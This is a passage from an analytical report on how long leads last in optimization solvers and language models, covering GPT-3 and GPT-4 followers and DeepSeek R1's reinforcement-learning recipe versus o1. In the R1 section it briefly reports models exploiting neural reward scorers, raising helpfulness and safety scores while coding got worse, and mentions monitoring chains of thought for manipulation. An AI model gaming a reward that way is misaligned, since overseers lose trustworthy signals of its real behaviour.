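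The gap is wider on harder problems. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023), from the team behind Alibaba's MindOpt solver, reprints Mittelmann's results on problems he calls slightly pathological. HiGHS took 19 times as long as Gurobi and SCIP 29 times, while COPT took about three times as long. The gap is narrower when solvers need only find a good plan quickly, without proving it is the best. On a 2026 test of this, HiGHS scored about four times worse than an average of commercial solvers, and SCIP nearly six times worse. NVIDIA's open cuOpt, running on a powerful graphics chip, scored about five times worse.

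Thorsten Koch and colleagues estimated in 2022 that better algorithms alone had made integer programming solvers about 50 times faster between 2001 and 2020, a speedup of roughly 1.2 times a year. At that pace, HiGHS's gap to COPT equals about ten years of progress. Converting speed into years this way is crude, but even half that lead would be far longer than any in SAT solving.

Comparisons with other commercial leaders have become hard to find. At a conference in 2018, Gurobi advertised that it was 2.69 times as fast as IBM's CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as FICO's Xpress on 99 of the 240 problems in a new test set. Gurobi had a representative on the committee that put the set together. Gurobi apologised before the conference ended, but IBM and FICO had Mittelmann remove their results from all his tests. Gurobi's results later returned, but Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*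 records that the company withdrew them in August 2024 and that MindOpt withdrew its own that December. His tables therefore don't show whether COPT has caught up with Gurobi.

### How quickly newcomers caught up

Zonghao Gu, Edward Rothberg and Robert Bixby founded Gurobi after years of work on CPLEX. By Mittelmann's account, they presented their first results in late 2008, after 18 months, and Gu and Rothberg had spent only nine of those months writing code. Gurobi overtook CPLEX sometime in the following decade.

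Cardinal Operations, a company in Shanghai, released the first version of COPT in 2019 and added integer programming about two years later. By autumn 2023 COPT took 1.5 times as long as Gurobi, and 1.7 times as long after Gurobi released a new version that year. At the historical rate of improvement, that put it two or three years behind Gurobi. COPT started long after SCIP and got this close within about four years of its first release, but the published results don't show it matching Gurobi.

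COPT's developers, like Gurobi's founders, had experience that most university groups lack. Qi Huangfu, a COPT developer, had worked at FICO, which owns Xpress, and had written much of the code from which HiGHS grew.

### Why the gap has lasted

Vendors might owe part of their advantage to tuning their solvers for the public test problems. Mittelmann checked for this in linear programming, which has no whole-number variables. He compared results on 49 public problems with results on a larger set that added 16 problems he keeps hidden. Some vendors' solvers did worse on the larger set. Huawei's OptVerse, for example, took 1.45 times as long as the fastest solver on the public problems and 1.76 times as long on the larger set. But COPT was fastest on both sets, and HiGHS took 17 times as long as COPT on both.

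Mittelmann's integer programming tests also gave reason to suspect tuning. In October 2025 OptVerse was slightly faster than COPT, averaging 117 seconds to 133. In newer tests, after he shuffled the problems into a new order, OptVerse needed 173 seconds and COPT needed 101. Some of that change may come from a new version of COPT. Tuning can affect the order among commercial solvers, but it doesn't explain why COPT stays so far ahead of HiGHS and SCIP.

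Secret code is a better explanation, because Gurobi's developers can read SCIP's code but SCIP's current developers can't read Gurobi's. Tobias Achterberg, who wrote the original SCIP, also later joined Gurobi. SCIP's developers do know part of what is in Gurobi, since its staff publish some of their methods.

COPT is the main evidence against secrecy explaining most of the gap between open and closed solvers. As far as anyone outside knows, its developers had no access to Gurobi's code either, yet they got much closer to Gurobi's speed than the open teams did. They may have brought unpublished methods from earlier jobs, as staff who move between AI developers can. But if a single hidden trick accounted for the gap, swapping a commercial component into an open solver might close much of it. Mittelmann also tests SCIP with CPLEX doing its linear programming, a step that solvers repeat throughout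 the search. In 2023 this cut SCIP's average time from 888 to 727 seconds, still almost nine times Gurobi's.

Commercial vendors also have better test problems. Customers send them models that run slowly, and the vendors can check every change against thousands of these. Gurobi's developers have described a test collection of more than 3,000 models from public and commercial sources. The open teams can test on public libraries like the one with 240 problems, which may not resemble what companies need to solve. It is hard to estimate how much speed the vendors gain from this, because they don't publish results on customers' models. COPT did well on public problems despite starting with few customers, so private models were probably not essential for catching up on those tests.

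Full-time paid staff seem to explain more of the speed gap between closed and open solvers than anything else. A solver gets faster through hundreds of small improvements that someone has to write, test and maintain. Doctoral students write much of SCIP, and they need results they can publish. HiGHS has had only a handful of developers. Both teams have left well-known improvements undone for years, although making them required no trade secrets. SCIP's standard version, for example, searches on one processor core, while commercial solvers have split the work across cores since before 2010. HiGHS began to use a 24-core machine effectively only with version 1.15.1, which GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) added to its comparison in September 2026.

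Staffing may also explain why SAT solving looks so different. One expert can write and maintain a leading SAT solver, and few companies would pay for a solver alone, so no vendor has hired a large team to build a faster solver than Kissat. Open rules helped Kissat's rivals catch up within a year, but those rivals were small academic groups competing with one another. A company with 20 full-time developers could read everything they publish without publishing its own work.

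## Language models after GPT-3 and GPT-4

The open and closed solvers come from different kinds of organisation, so comparing them can't isolate how publishing a method affects a lead. GPT-3 and GPT-4 allow a closer comparison because OpenAI made both. It described GPT-3's method in detail in May 2020, although it kept the weights private. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model. Rivals took seven months to train a better model than GPT-3, and 12 months to release a better one than GPT-4. Open-weight developers took 23 months to match GPT-3 and 16 months to match GPT-4.

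### The models that followed GPT-3

The fullest record of GPT-3's followers is a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, who spent about 500 hours on it and consulted about 30 experts. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was trained to predict the next word of a text, using at least 10²³ arithmetic operations and enough text for its size. It also had to use all its parameters for every word, which excluded models that use only part of the network at a time. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is only a rough guide to ability because a team can use compute inefficiently, so Cottier also compared benchmark scores.

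By September 2022 he had found 13 models that met the definition. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3 and two that did not meet it. The table lists the main followers and his judgement of each.

| Model | Developer | Trained | Made public | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | About June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
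| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | About July 2021 | October 2021 | Better |
| PaLM | Google | About November 2021 | April 2022 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | Worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar, later revised to worse |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | By August 2022 | August 2022 | Probably better |

The seven months between GPT-3 and Gopher understate how long copying took, because DeepMind had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that his colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he joined, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google had the staff and chips to match GPT-3 but took about 18 months to do so with PaLM. A former Google engineer doubted that this had been a priority there.

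The 23-month lag for OPT-175B may be too short. Meta's model scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, the limit Cottier had set for a successful replication. Readers then told him that people who used both models found OPT-175B much worse. In January 2023 he added a note agreeing that it was very likely significantly less capable overall, and said he probably wouldn't have counted it if he had started the project then. Without OPT-175B, the open match was GLM-130B, which came after 26 months, though researchers had to request its weights. Under a stricter standard, the match might not have come until February 2023, 33 months after OpenAI's paper, when Meta reported that a small version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests.

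### What slowed the followers

Compute accounted for about 87% of what a GPT-3-like project spent on compute and salaries together, by Cottier's estimate. The amount a developer needed depended heavily on its skill, and he modelled the total cost as

*B* = *K* × *Q* × *P* × *D* / *U*

*Q* is the number of operations in the final training run, and *P* is the list price of an operation on a rented chip running at full speed. *D* is the share of the list price that the developer pays, and *U* is the share of the chip's full speed that it achieves. *K* is the project's total compute, including tests and failed runs, divided by the compute of the final run.

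In 2022, *Q* × *P* for GPT-3 came to about $0.8 million. A top laboratory that owned its chips might pay 30% of the list price, reach half of full speed, and use as much compute on tests as on the final run. Training would then cost it 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.5, or about $1 million. A small team with some experience might rent chips at 63% of the list price, reach 30% of full speed, and use four times as much compute on tests as on the final run. Building the same model from the same published paper would cost that team about $8.6 million, partly because it has less know-how and partly because it lacks its own data centre. These figures are rough, and Cottier called his cost model simplistic, but they show how a follower can know the whole method and still be unable to afford to build the model.

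Hiring engineers was the next obstacle. Cottier found that about 40% of the people on these projects worked on infrastructure, such as splitting a model across many chips and keeping those chips in use. He thought a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told him that universities struggled most with hiring engineers to write the training code, a job that gives doctoral students little to publish.

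Developers also held their results back, which kept useful lessons from those further behind. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing the paper. A senior OpenAI employee later said the company had delayed the paper while worrying that someone else would publish first. DeepMind also held Gopher back, and Irving said the company withheld the code and weights to limit the spread of something potentially harmful.

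### What helped them

Waiting made GPT-3 much cheaper to copy. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Meta trained OPT-175B on NVIDIA's A100 chips, which have 2.5 times the peak speed of the V100s used for GPT-3. The two chips rented for similar prices in 2022. Meta also reported reaching 47% of peak speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Together, the faster chips and higher utilization give a factor of about 5.6, which is most of the sevenfold saving, though developers may not measure their chips' speed in the same way.

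Free software made the engineering easier. In April 2021 NVIDIA researchers published a guide to training a model across thousands of chips, along with an updated version of their Megatron-LM code, which Meta, AI21 Labs and EleutherAI all built on. OpenAI had not released its own training software. Cottier estimated that the lack of such code delayed EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers, by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. He also estimated that a follower needs about 8% less compute when a model's training settings are published. If these guesses are right, hiding code and settings slows a strong rival only slightly once it knows the main idea.

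Publicity may have helped rivals more than software did. GPT-3's paper appeared on 28 May 2020, without the blog post that OpenAI usually wrote for major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their peak until 11 July. They peaked in the week of 19 July, after early users had shown the model writing working code. Cottier extrapolated earlier trends in training compute and judged that GPT-3 had arrived about 11 months earlier than expected. He guessed that GPT-3's example brought DeepMind's and Google's work forward by six months, and he based his six-month estimate for independent rediscovery on that guess. He couldn't tell whether the paper, the publicity or private knowledge had sped up their work.

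### Whether EleutherAI could have been faster

EleutherAI's volunteers formed the group in July 2020 to build a public copy of GPT-3. Most were software engineers and hobbyists from outside academic AI research. They first used chips that Google lent to researchers, but these were not enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its new hardware, then gave the group free computing time. The volunteers trained several models of up to six billion parameters before GPT-NeoX-20B. That model has 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and took less than a third as much compute to train.

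Cottier blames a shortage of chips for EleutherAI's failure to match GPT-3. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told him that the group could probably have done it if CoreWeave had offered more chips. After reading a draft, Black put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40–50%. Cottier thought that was too confident, because a team that has never trained a model of that size doesn't know what will go wrong.

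Black's account is hard to reconcile with the claim that EleutherAI could have matched GPT-3 sooner but chose not to, although the group did choose to use its limited compute on smaller models first. The dispute makes little difference to the length of the lead, because the date Cottier considered for a successful EleutherAI copy was February 2022, only three months before Meta released OPT-175B. For the open lag to have been much shorter, EleutherAI would have needed far more compute in 2021.

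### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

In December 2022, Cottier estimated a 70% chance that the leading developers would publish less about their language models than they had over the previous three years. Three months later, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

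"GPT-4 Technical Report" confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer that OpenAI had first trained to predict the next word and then adjusted using people's ratings of its answers. It listed GPT-4's scores on many exams and benchmarks, and said that OpenAI had predicted some of its performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Rivals therefore learned how good a model could be and that scaling up still improved performance, much as DeepMind and Google had learned from GPT-3.

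OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 67 times as many as GPT-3's. The estimate is based on very little public information, and its 90% interval runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

### The year in which GPT-4 led

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the first rival model to pass GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the date in the model's official name, 29 February 2024, but Anthropic released it on 4 March. By either date, GPT-4 had led its rivals for just under a year.

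Google had already claimed to beat GPT-4 in December 2023, when it announced Gemini Ultra and said the model scored higher on 30 of 32 benchmarks. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, Gemini Ultra scored 90% to GPT-4's 86%, but Google had let it make 32 attempts at each question and combined them. When both models made one attempt at each question, Gemini Ultra scored 84%.

Results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, show how much the choice of test matters. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Epoch AI tested these models itself and estimated the training compute of those whose developers had disclosed enough information.

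| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (operations) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June version | June 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | Closed | No estimate | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | Open | 8.1 × 10²³ | 25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | Closed | No estimate | 43% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Closed | No estimate | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | Open | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
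| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | Open | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% |

On this test alone, Anthropic matched GPT-4 after four months, with Claude 2. But GPT-4 scored barely above chance, and the scores have a standard deviation of about three points, so the test couldn't separate models at that level. The ECI combines many benchmarks, so its estimate of nearly a year is better. The table also shows that OpenAI had improved its own model in the meantime. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 15 points but the newer GPT-4 Turbo by only five.

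### How Epoch AI dated the open-weight match

The figure of 16 months comes from Epoch AI's November 2024 estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. On benchmarks, open-weight models took between five and 22 months to equal a closed model's score, depending on the test. In training compute, the largest open models ran about 15 months behind the largest closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fitted that trend, appearing 16 months after GPT-4 and using a comparable amount of compute.

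The 16-month open lag therefore partly reflects how long it took someone to spend as much as OpenAI and then give the model away. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 3 70B passed GPT-4 after 13 months with well under half of GPT-4's compute, and DeepSeek-V2 did so a few weeks later with about a twentieth. Using either date would shorten the lag, but these results are weaker evidence of a general match, since a smaller model can do well on science questions and still trail on other work.

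### Comparing like with like

OpenAI's lead over closed rivals appears to have grown from seven months to 12 because the two figures use different kinds of date. The first runs until DeepMind finished training Gopher, and the second until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic hasn't said when it finished training Opus, but the model's training data ran to August 2023, so training must have ended between then and February 2024. The table measures both leads in the same ways.

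| Measure of the lead | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement to a rival finishing training | 7 months | 5 to 11 months |
| OpenAI finishing training to a rival finishing training | 14 months | 12 to 18 months |
| OpenAI's announcement to a rival's announcement | 16 months | 12 months |
| OpenAI's announcement to an open-weight match | 23 months or more | 16 months |

The first two rows don't clearly show that GPT-4's lead was longer, and the third suggests that it was shorter. In the third row, GPT-3's rival is Megatron-Turing NLG, the first announced model that was better than GPT-3. Only the open-weight match shows a large change, which would be larger still if Cottier's doubts about OPT-175B are right.

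### Secrecy, compute or a late start

OpenAI's secrecy may have made GPT-4 harder to match than GPT-3, but rivals did not need to recover its design to match its results. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis published what it said were GPT-4's specifications, including an architecture that uses only part of the network for each word, but OpenAI never confirmed them. Meta built Llama 3.1 405B as an ordinary transformer, which uses all of its parameters for every word, and matched GPT-4 with public methods, better data and a great deal of compute.

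Secrecy also couldn't stop former employees from using what they already knew. Former OpenAI employees, some of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became the first company to surpass GPT-4. They had left before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they probably brought experience of large training runs rather than the specific methods used to train it.

Compute explains more of the delay in matching GPT-4. Meta trained Llama 2 with about a twenty-sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and the model did no better than chance on GPQA Diamond. A year later Meta used 47 times as much compute as it had for Llama 2 and passed GPT-4. But DeepSeek-V2's score suggests that by mid-2024 a follower could use better methods to make up for much of the difference in compute. Cheaper compute can't explain why open models matched GPT-4 faster than they had matched GPT-3, because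 matching GPT-4 cost far more.

A late start better explains the 23-month gap between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. Meta worked on OPT-175B for 78 days, including 33 days of training, and published it about four months later, so 16 or 17 months had passed before the project began. Falling compute prices and better free software made the project easier in that time, but a company of Meta's size could have paid the earlier price. It hadn't yet decided that a copy of GPT-3 was worth having. By the time GPT-4 appeared, ChatGPT had been popular for months, and Google, Meta and Anthropic were competing to build better language models. Several companies were also willing to release their weights for free. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 2, which scored 49% on GPQA Diamond, the day after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

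Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 doesn't show how much secrecy lengthened GPT-4's lead. Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing its methods, but the cost of a leading model and the number of companies trying to build one also rose sharply. The added competition could have shortened the lead and hidden a real effect of secrecy. The evidence doesn't rule out that a closed model would have matched GPT-4 after eight months instead of 12 if OpenAI had published its method. Cottier warned that he was generalising from a few cases in a narrow field, with many estimates uncertain by a factor of ten, and GPT-4 adds only one more case.

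These cases are evidence against the idea that withholding a method is enough to keep well-funded rivals from catching up for several years. They are weaker evidence about methods that differ in kind from what rivals already use, because GPT-4 was, as far as outsiders can tell, mainly a larger and better-trained version of a familiar kind of model. OpenAI's next big step was o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, it scored 20 points above the best downloadable model of the time on GPQA Diamond.

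## Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, and kept its training method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights and a description of its training. Rivals had also matched GPT-4 without knowing how it was trained, but largely by spending more on a familiar kind of model. Matching o1 meant finding a training method that nobody had published in working form.

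### What OpenAI disclosed

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI attributed o1's gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model learned to write a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps before an answer), correct its mistakes and change approach. OpenAI also published two charts that a rival could use. One showed accuracy rising smoothly with more reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with more thinking time per question.

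OpenAI didn't describe the algorithm, the practice questions or the way it scored answers. It published o1-preview's reasoning on several example problems, but users saw only a summary of each chain of thought. OpenAI's reasons for hiding the raw chains included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring them for signs that a model was manipulating people.

The gains on reasoning tests were large. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems with one attempt at each and o1-preview solved 45%. The full o1, which OpenAI didn't release until December, solved 74%.

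### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model it had already trained to predict text. It first turned V3-Base into an experimental model called R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning and no worked examples from people (Guo, Yang et al., 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

The practice questions all had answers that a program could check. In mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. For programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. Science questions were multiple choice. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. A second rule, which counted equally, rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in separately marked parts of the response. Neither rule scored the content of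 the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score responses because models learn to exploit the scoring network's mistakes.

The training rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), came from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which DeepSeek published seven months before o1. The model attempts each question 16 times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If an attempt earns reward *r*, its advantage is

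*A* = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

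GRPO then adjusts the model to increase the average, over all attempts, of

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*) × *A*) − *β* × *D*

Here *ρ* is how likely the updated model is to write the attempt, divided by how likely the earlier version was. The clip function holds *ρ* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, so changing the model too much on one batch of attempts does not improve the objective. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a recent copy of itself, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for drifting. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and compute.

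R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, making about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Early in training, it almost never wrote "wait" while reasoning, but it did so often after about 8,000 steps.

R1-Zero was hard to use, however. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and it followed formatting instructions much less reliably than DeepSeek's ordinary chatbot. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from V3-Base in four further stages:

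1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable solutions. R1-Zero wrote the originals, and people and another model rewrote them in a more natural style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model solve many more problems and kept only the correct solutions. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on about 600,000 of these and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
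4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The first stage of training made the model worse at mathematics, cutting its AIME score to 59%, but later stages raised it to 79.8%. In the fourth stage, DeepSeek used neural networks to score helpfulness and safety, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. When they were used for longer, the model learned to raise those scores while its programming got worse.

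R1-Zero is better evidence than R1 that a model can learn to reason at length without human demonstrations, because R1's training also used human editing. But R1-Zero's original training included a great deal of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek thinks let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

### What the training cost

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account by the same team, reports that training took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 NVIDIA H800 chips, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same machines. The two runs together lasted less than 12 days, so little of the 130-day lag was spent on the final training runs.

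The $294,000 doesn't cover salaries, the earlier experiments or the training of V3-Base, which by DeepSeek's account took about 2.8 million GPU-hours and cost about $5.6 million. Reinforcement learning added only about 5% to those GPU-hours. A rival that already had a strong base model could therefore copy this step cheaply.

DeepSeek also used R1's solutions to train six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after this training. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47%. Once a large model can reason, training a small model on its solutions takes less compute and works better than training the small model with reinforcement learning.

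### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek took o1's December results from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble using o1 from mainland China. The table adds the results OpenAI published in September. The two companies may have tested their models differently, especially on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

| Test | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
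|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH | 85.5% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but trailed even o1-preview on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. It correctly answered 30% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 47% for o1, and scored 53% on Aider's code-editing test, compared with o1's 62%. These gaps are to be expected, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems adds little factual knowledge.

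Models can do well on an old contest if its problems were in their training text. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after DeepSeek released R1. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, so R1's mathematical ability was real, though slightly below o1's.

### The small copies of early 2025

Several groups soon announced cheap reasoning models. The press often treated them as copies of o1 or R1, but each reproduced only part of the original result.

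TinyZero, by the Berkeley doctoral student Jiayi Pan and colleagues, appeared within a week of R1 and came closest to repeating R1-Zero's method. The group trained small Qwen models by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For less than $30, a model with three billion parameters learned to propose a solution, check it and try again. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, only guessed. TinyZero confirmed that reward alone can produce this behaviour, but only on a narrow puzzle. Its models didn't become good at mathematics in general.

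Another Berkeley group released Sky-T1 ten days before R1 came out, so it can't have been copied from R1. The group fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 17,000 examples, mostly written by QwQ, a reasoning model that Alibaba had released in November 2024. This cost less than $450. In the group's own tests, Sky-T1 was about level with o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, but it scored about 57% on GPQA Diamond, compared with o1-preview's 73%.

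Researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere trained s1 without reinforcement learning, using just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost well under $50. When s1 began to end its reasoning early, a program added the word "Wait" to make it continue. It solved 57% of the 2024 AIME, more than o1-preview, but scored only about 60% on GPQA Diamond.

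Open-R1, a project by the AI company Hugging Face, had the broadest aim. DeepSeek had released R1's weights but not its training code or full data, and Open-R1 set out to rebuild both. It used R1 to write solutions to hundreds of thousands of math problems, on up to 512 GPUs, and published them. By May 2025 it had finished the first of three planned steps, reproducing the small models trained on R1's solutions. It hadn't yet reproduced R1-Zero at full scale.

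Like the LLaMA-based chatbots of March 2023, Sky-T1 and s1 were cheap because they started from a model that someone else had paid to train. They also relied on an existing reasoning model to generate their training examples, so they provide little evidence of how long it takes to develop reasoning ability without one.

### Google, Anthropic and xAI

The other large American developers followed within months. Google released an experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December 2024, 14 weeks after o1-preview. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced Grok 3 with a reasoning mode on 17 February 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week later. Google released the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. By these dates, OpenAI's lead over its closed rivals in reasoning models lasted three to six and a half months, depending on which Google model counts as the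 match.

xAI and Anthropic released their models four and five weeks after R1. That is very little time to read DeepSeek's paper, train a large model and test it, so both companies had probably started well before R1 appeared.

### Why the match took only four months

Much of the groundwork was public. By 2022 researchers had found that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, and that they improve when fine-tuned on their own correct solutions. DeepSeek had already published GRPO. In August 2024, researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind reported that giving a model more computation per question can improve its answers more than making it larger.

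But some of the published ideas didn't work for DeepSeek, which succeeded with a simpler method. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, an approach OpenAI had published in 2023, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. It also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. A language model can continue a sentence in vastly more ways than the few dozen legal moves in a chess position, and DeepSeek couldn't train a network to judge unfinished answers well enough to guide the search.

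Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale. That knowledge is most useful when small tests fail, as DeepSeek's did. Its early attempts with models of seven billion and 16 billion parameters didn't meaningfully improve results on the AIME, and pure reinforcement learning worked only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A team that didn't know about o1 could reasonably have given up after the small models failed. DeepSeek hasn't said whether o1 persuaded it to continue, so its influence here is a guess. Cottier made a similar guess about GPT-3's effect on DeepMind and Google.

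Other evidence suggests that rivals were already close. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. Alibaba released its QwQ preview eight days later. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that QwQ scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, more than o1-preview, so the matching lag on that test was 11 weeks. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced a reasoning model on the day DeepSeek released the full R1. Several companies are unlikely to have started from nothing in September and finished so close together, though news of o1 may have sped them all up.

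DeepSeek's test on Qwen2-Math-7B bears on whether rivals could have found the method on their own. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, so its training text can't have included o1's reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the 2024 AIME to 22.3%, from 7.9% for the ordinary version. DeepSeek's wording is ambiguous, but it may mean that the experiment took place before o1 came out, in which case DeepSeek would have found the method independently. Even then, its score would have been far below o1-preview's 45%.

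Four months may be a poor estimate of how long a rival needs to find a secret method unaided. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, in which case R1 was partly distilled from them. The four months are also counted from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems, and later reports linked it to o1. If these reports were right, OpenAI had an early form of the method at least 14 months before DeepSeek released R1.

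### How R1 compared with later closed models

R1 matched a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. On 20 December 2024, a month before R1's release, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it solved 96.7% of the 2024 AIME and 87.7% of GPQA Diamond. R1's scores were about 17 and 16 points lower. OpenAI didn't release o3 until April 2025, so users couldn't use it when R1 came out, and the released version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

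The next table uses a late-2025 edition of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The R1 score is for DeepSeek's May 2025 update, which was stronger than the original.

| Model | Tested version released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 134.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 140.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 139.1 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 144.2 |
| R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 139.6 |
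| Gemini 2.5 Pro, preview | 5 June 2025 | 146.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |

Five months after o1's release, the updated R1 was about level with o1 and more than four points behind o3. By August, GPT-5 was ten points ahead of the updated R1. When DeepSeek caught up with the first generation of reasoning models, OpenAI and Google were already selling the second.

o1-preview's lead was large in mathematics but much smaller across the whole range of benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't use long reasoning, scored 133.6 on the same index in October 2024, only a point below o1-preview. Rivals were therefore closer overall than the AIME scores suggest.

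R1's delay is similar on a different index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each open-weight release and the first closed model that scored at least as high. For the original R1, the gap is 130 days, back to the day o1-preview came out. R1 therefore outscored every earlier closed model on that index, but not the best model OpenAI released that day. By the same method, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out.

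## Breakthroughs matched slowly or not at all

Rivals took about a year to pass GPT-4 and four months to match o1. Some famous systems went unmatched for longer, and one still has no equal after more than seven years. These long lags are evidence of a lasting algorithmic lead only where capable rivals tried to close the gap.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of five neural-network players, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. Later that month OpenAI let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. Both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) described the method that December, but OpenAI kept the code and the networks private.

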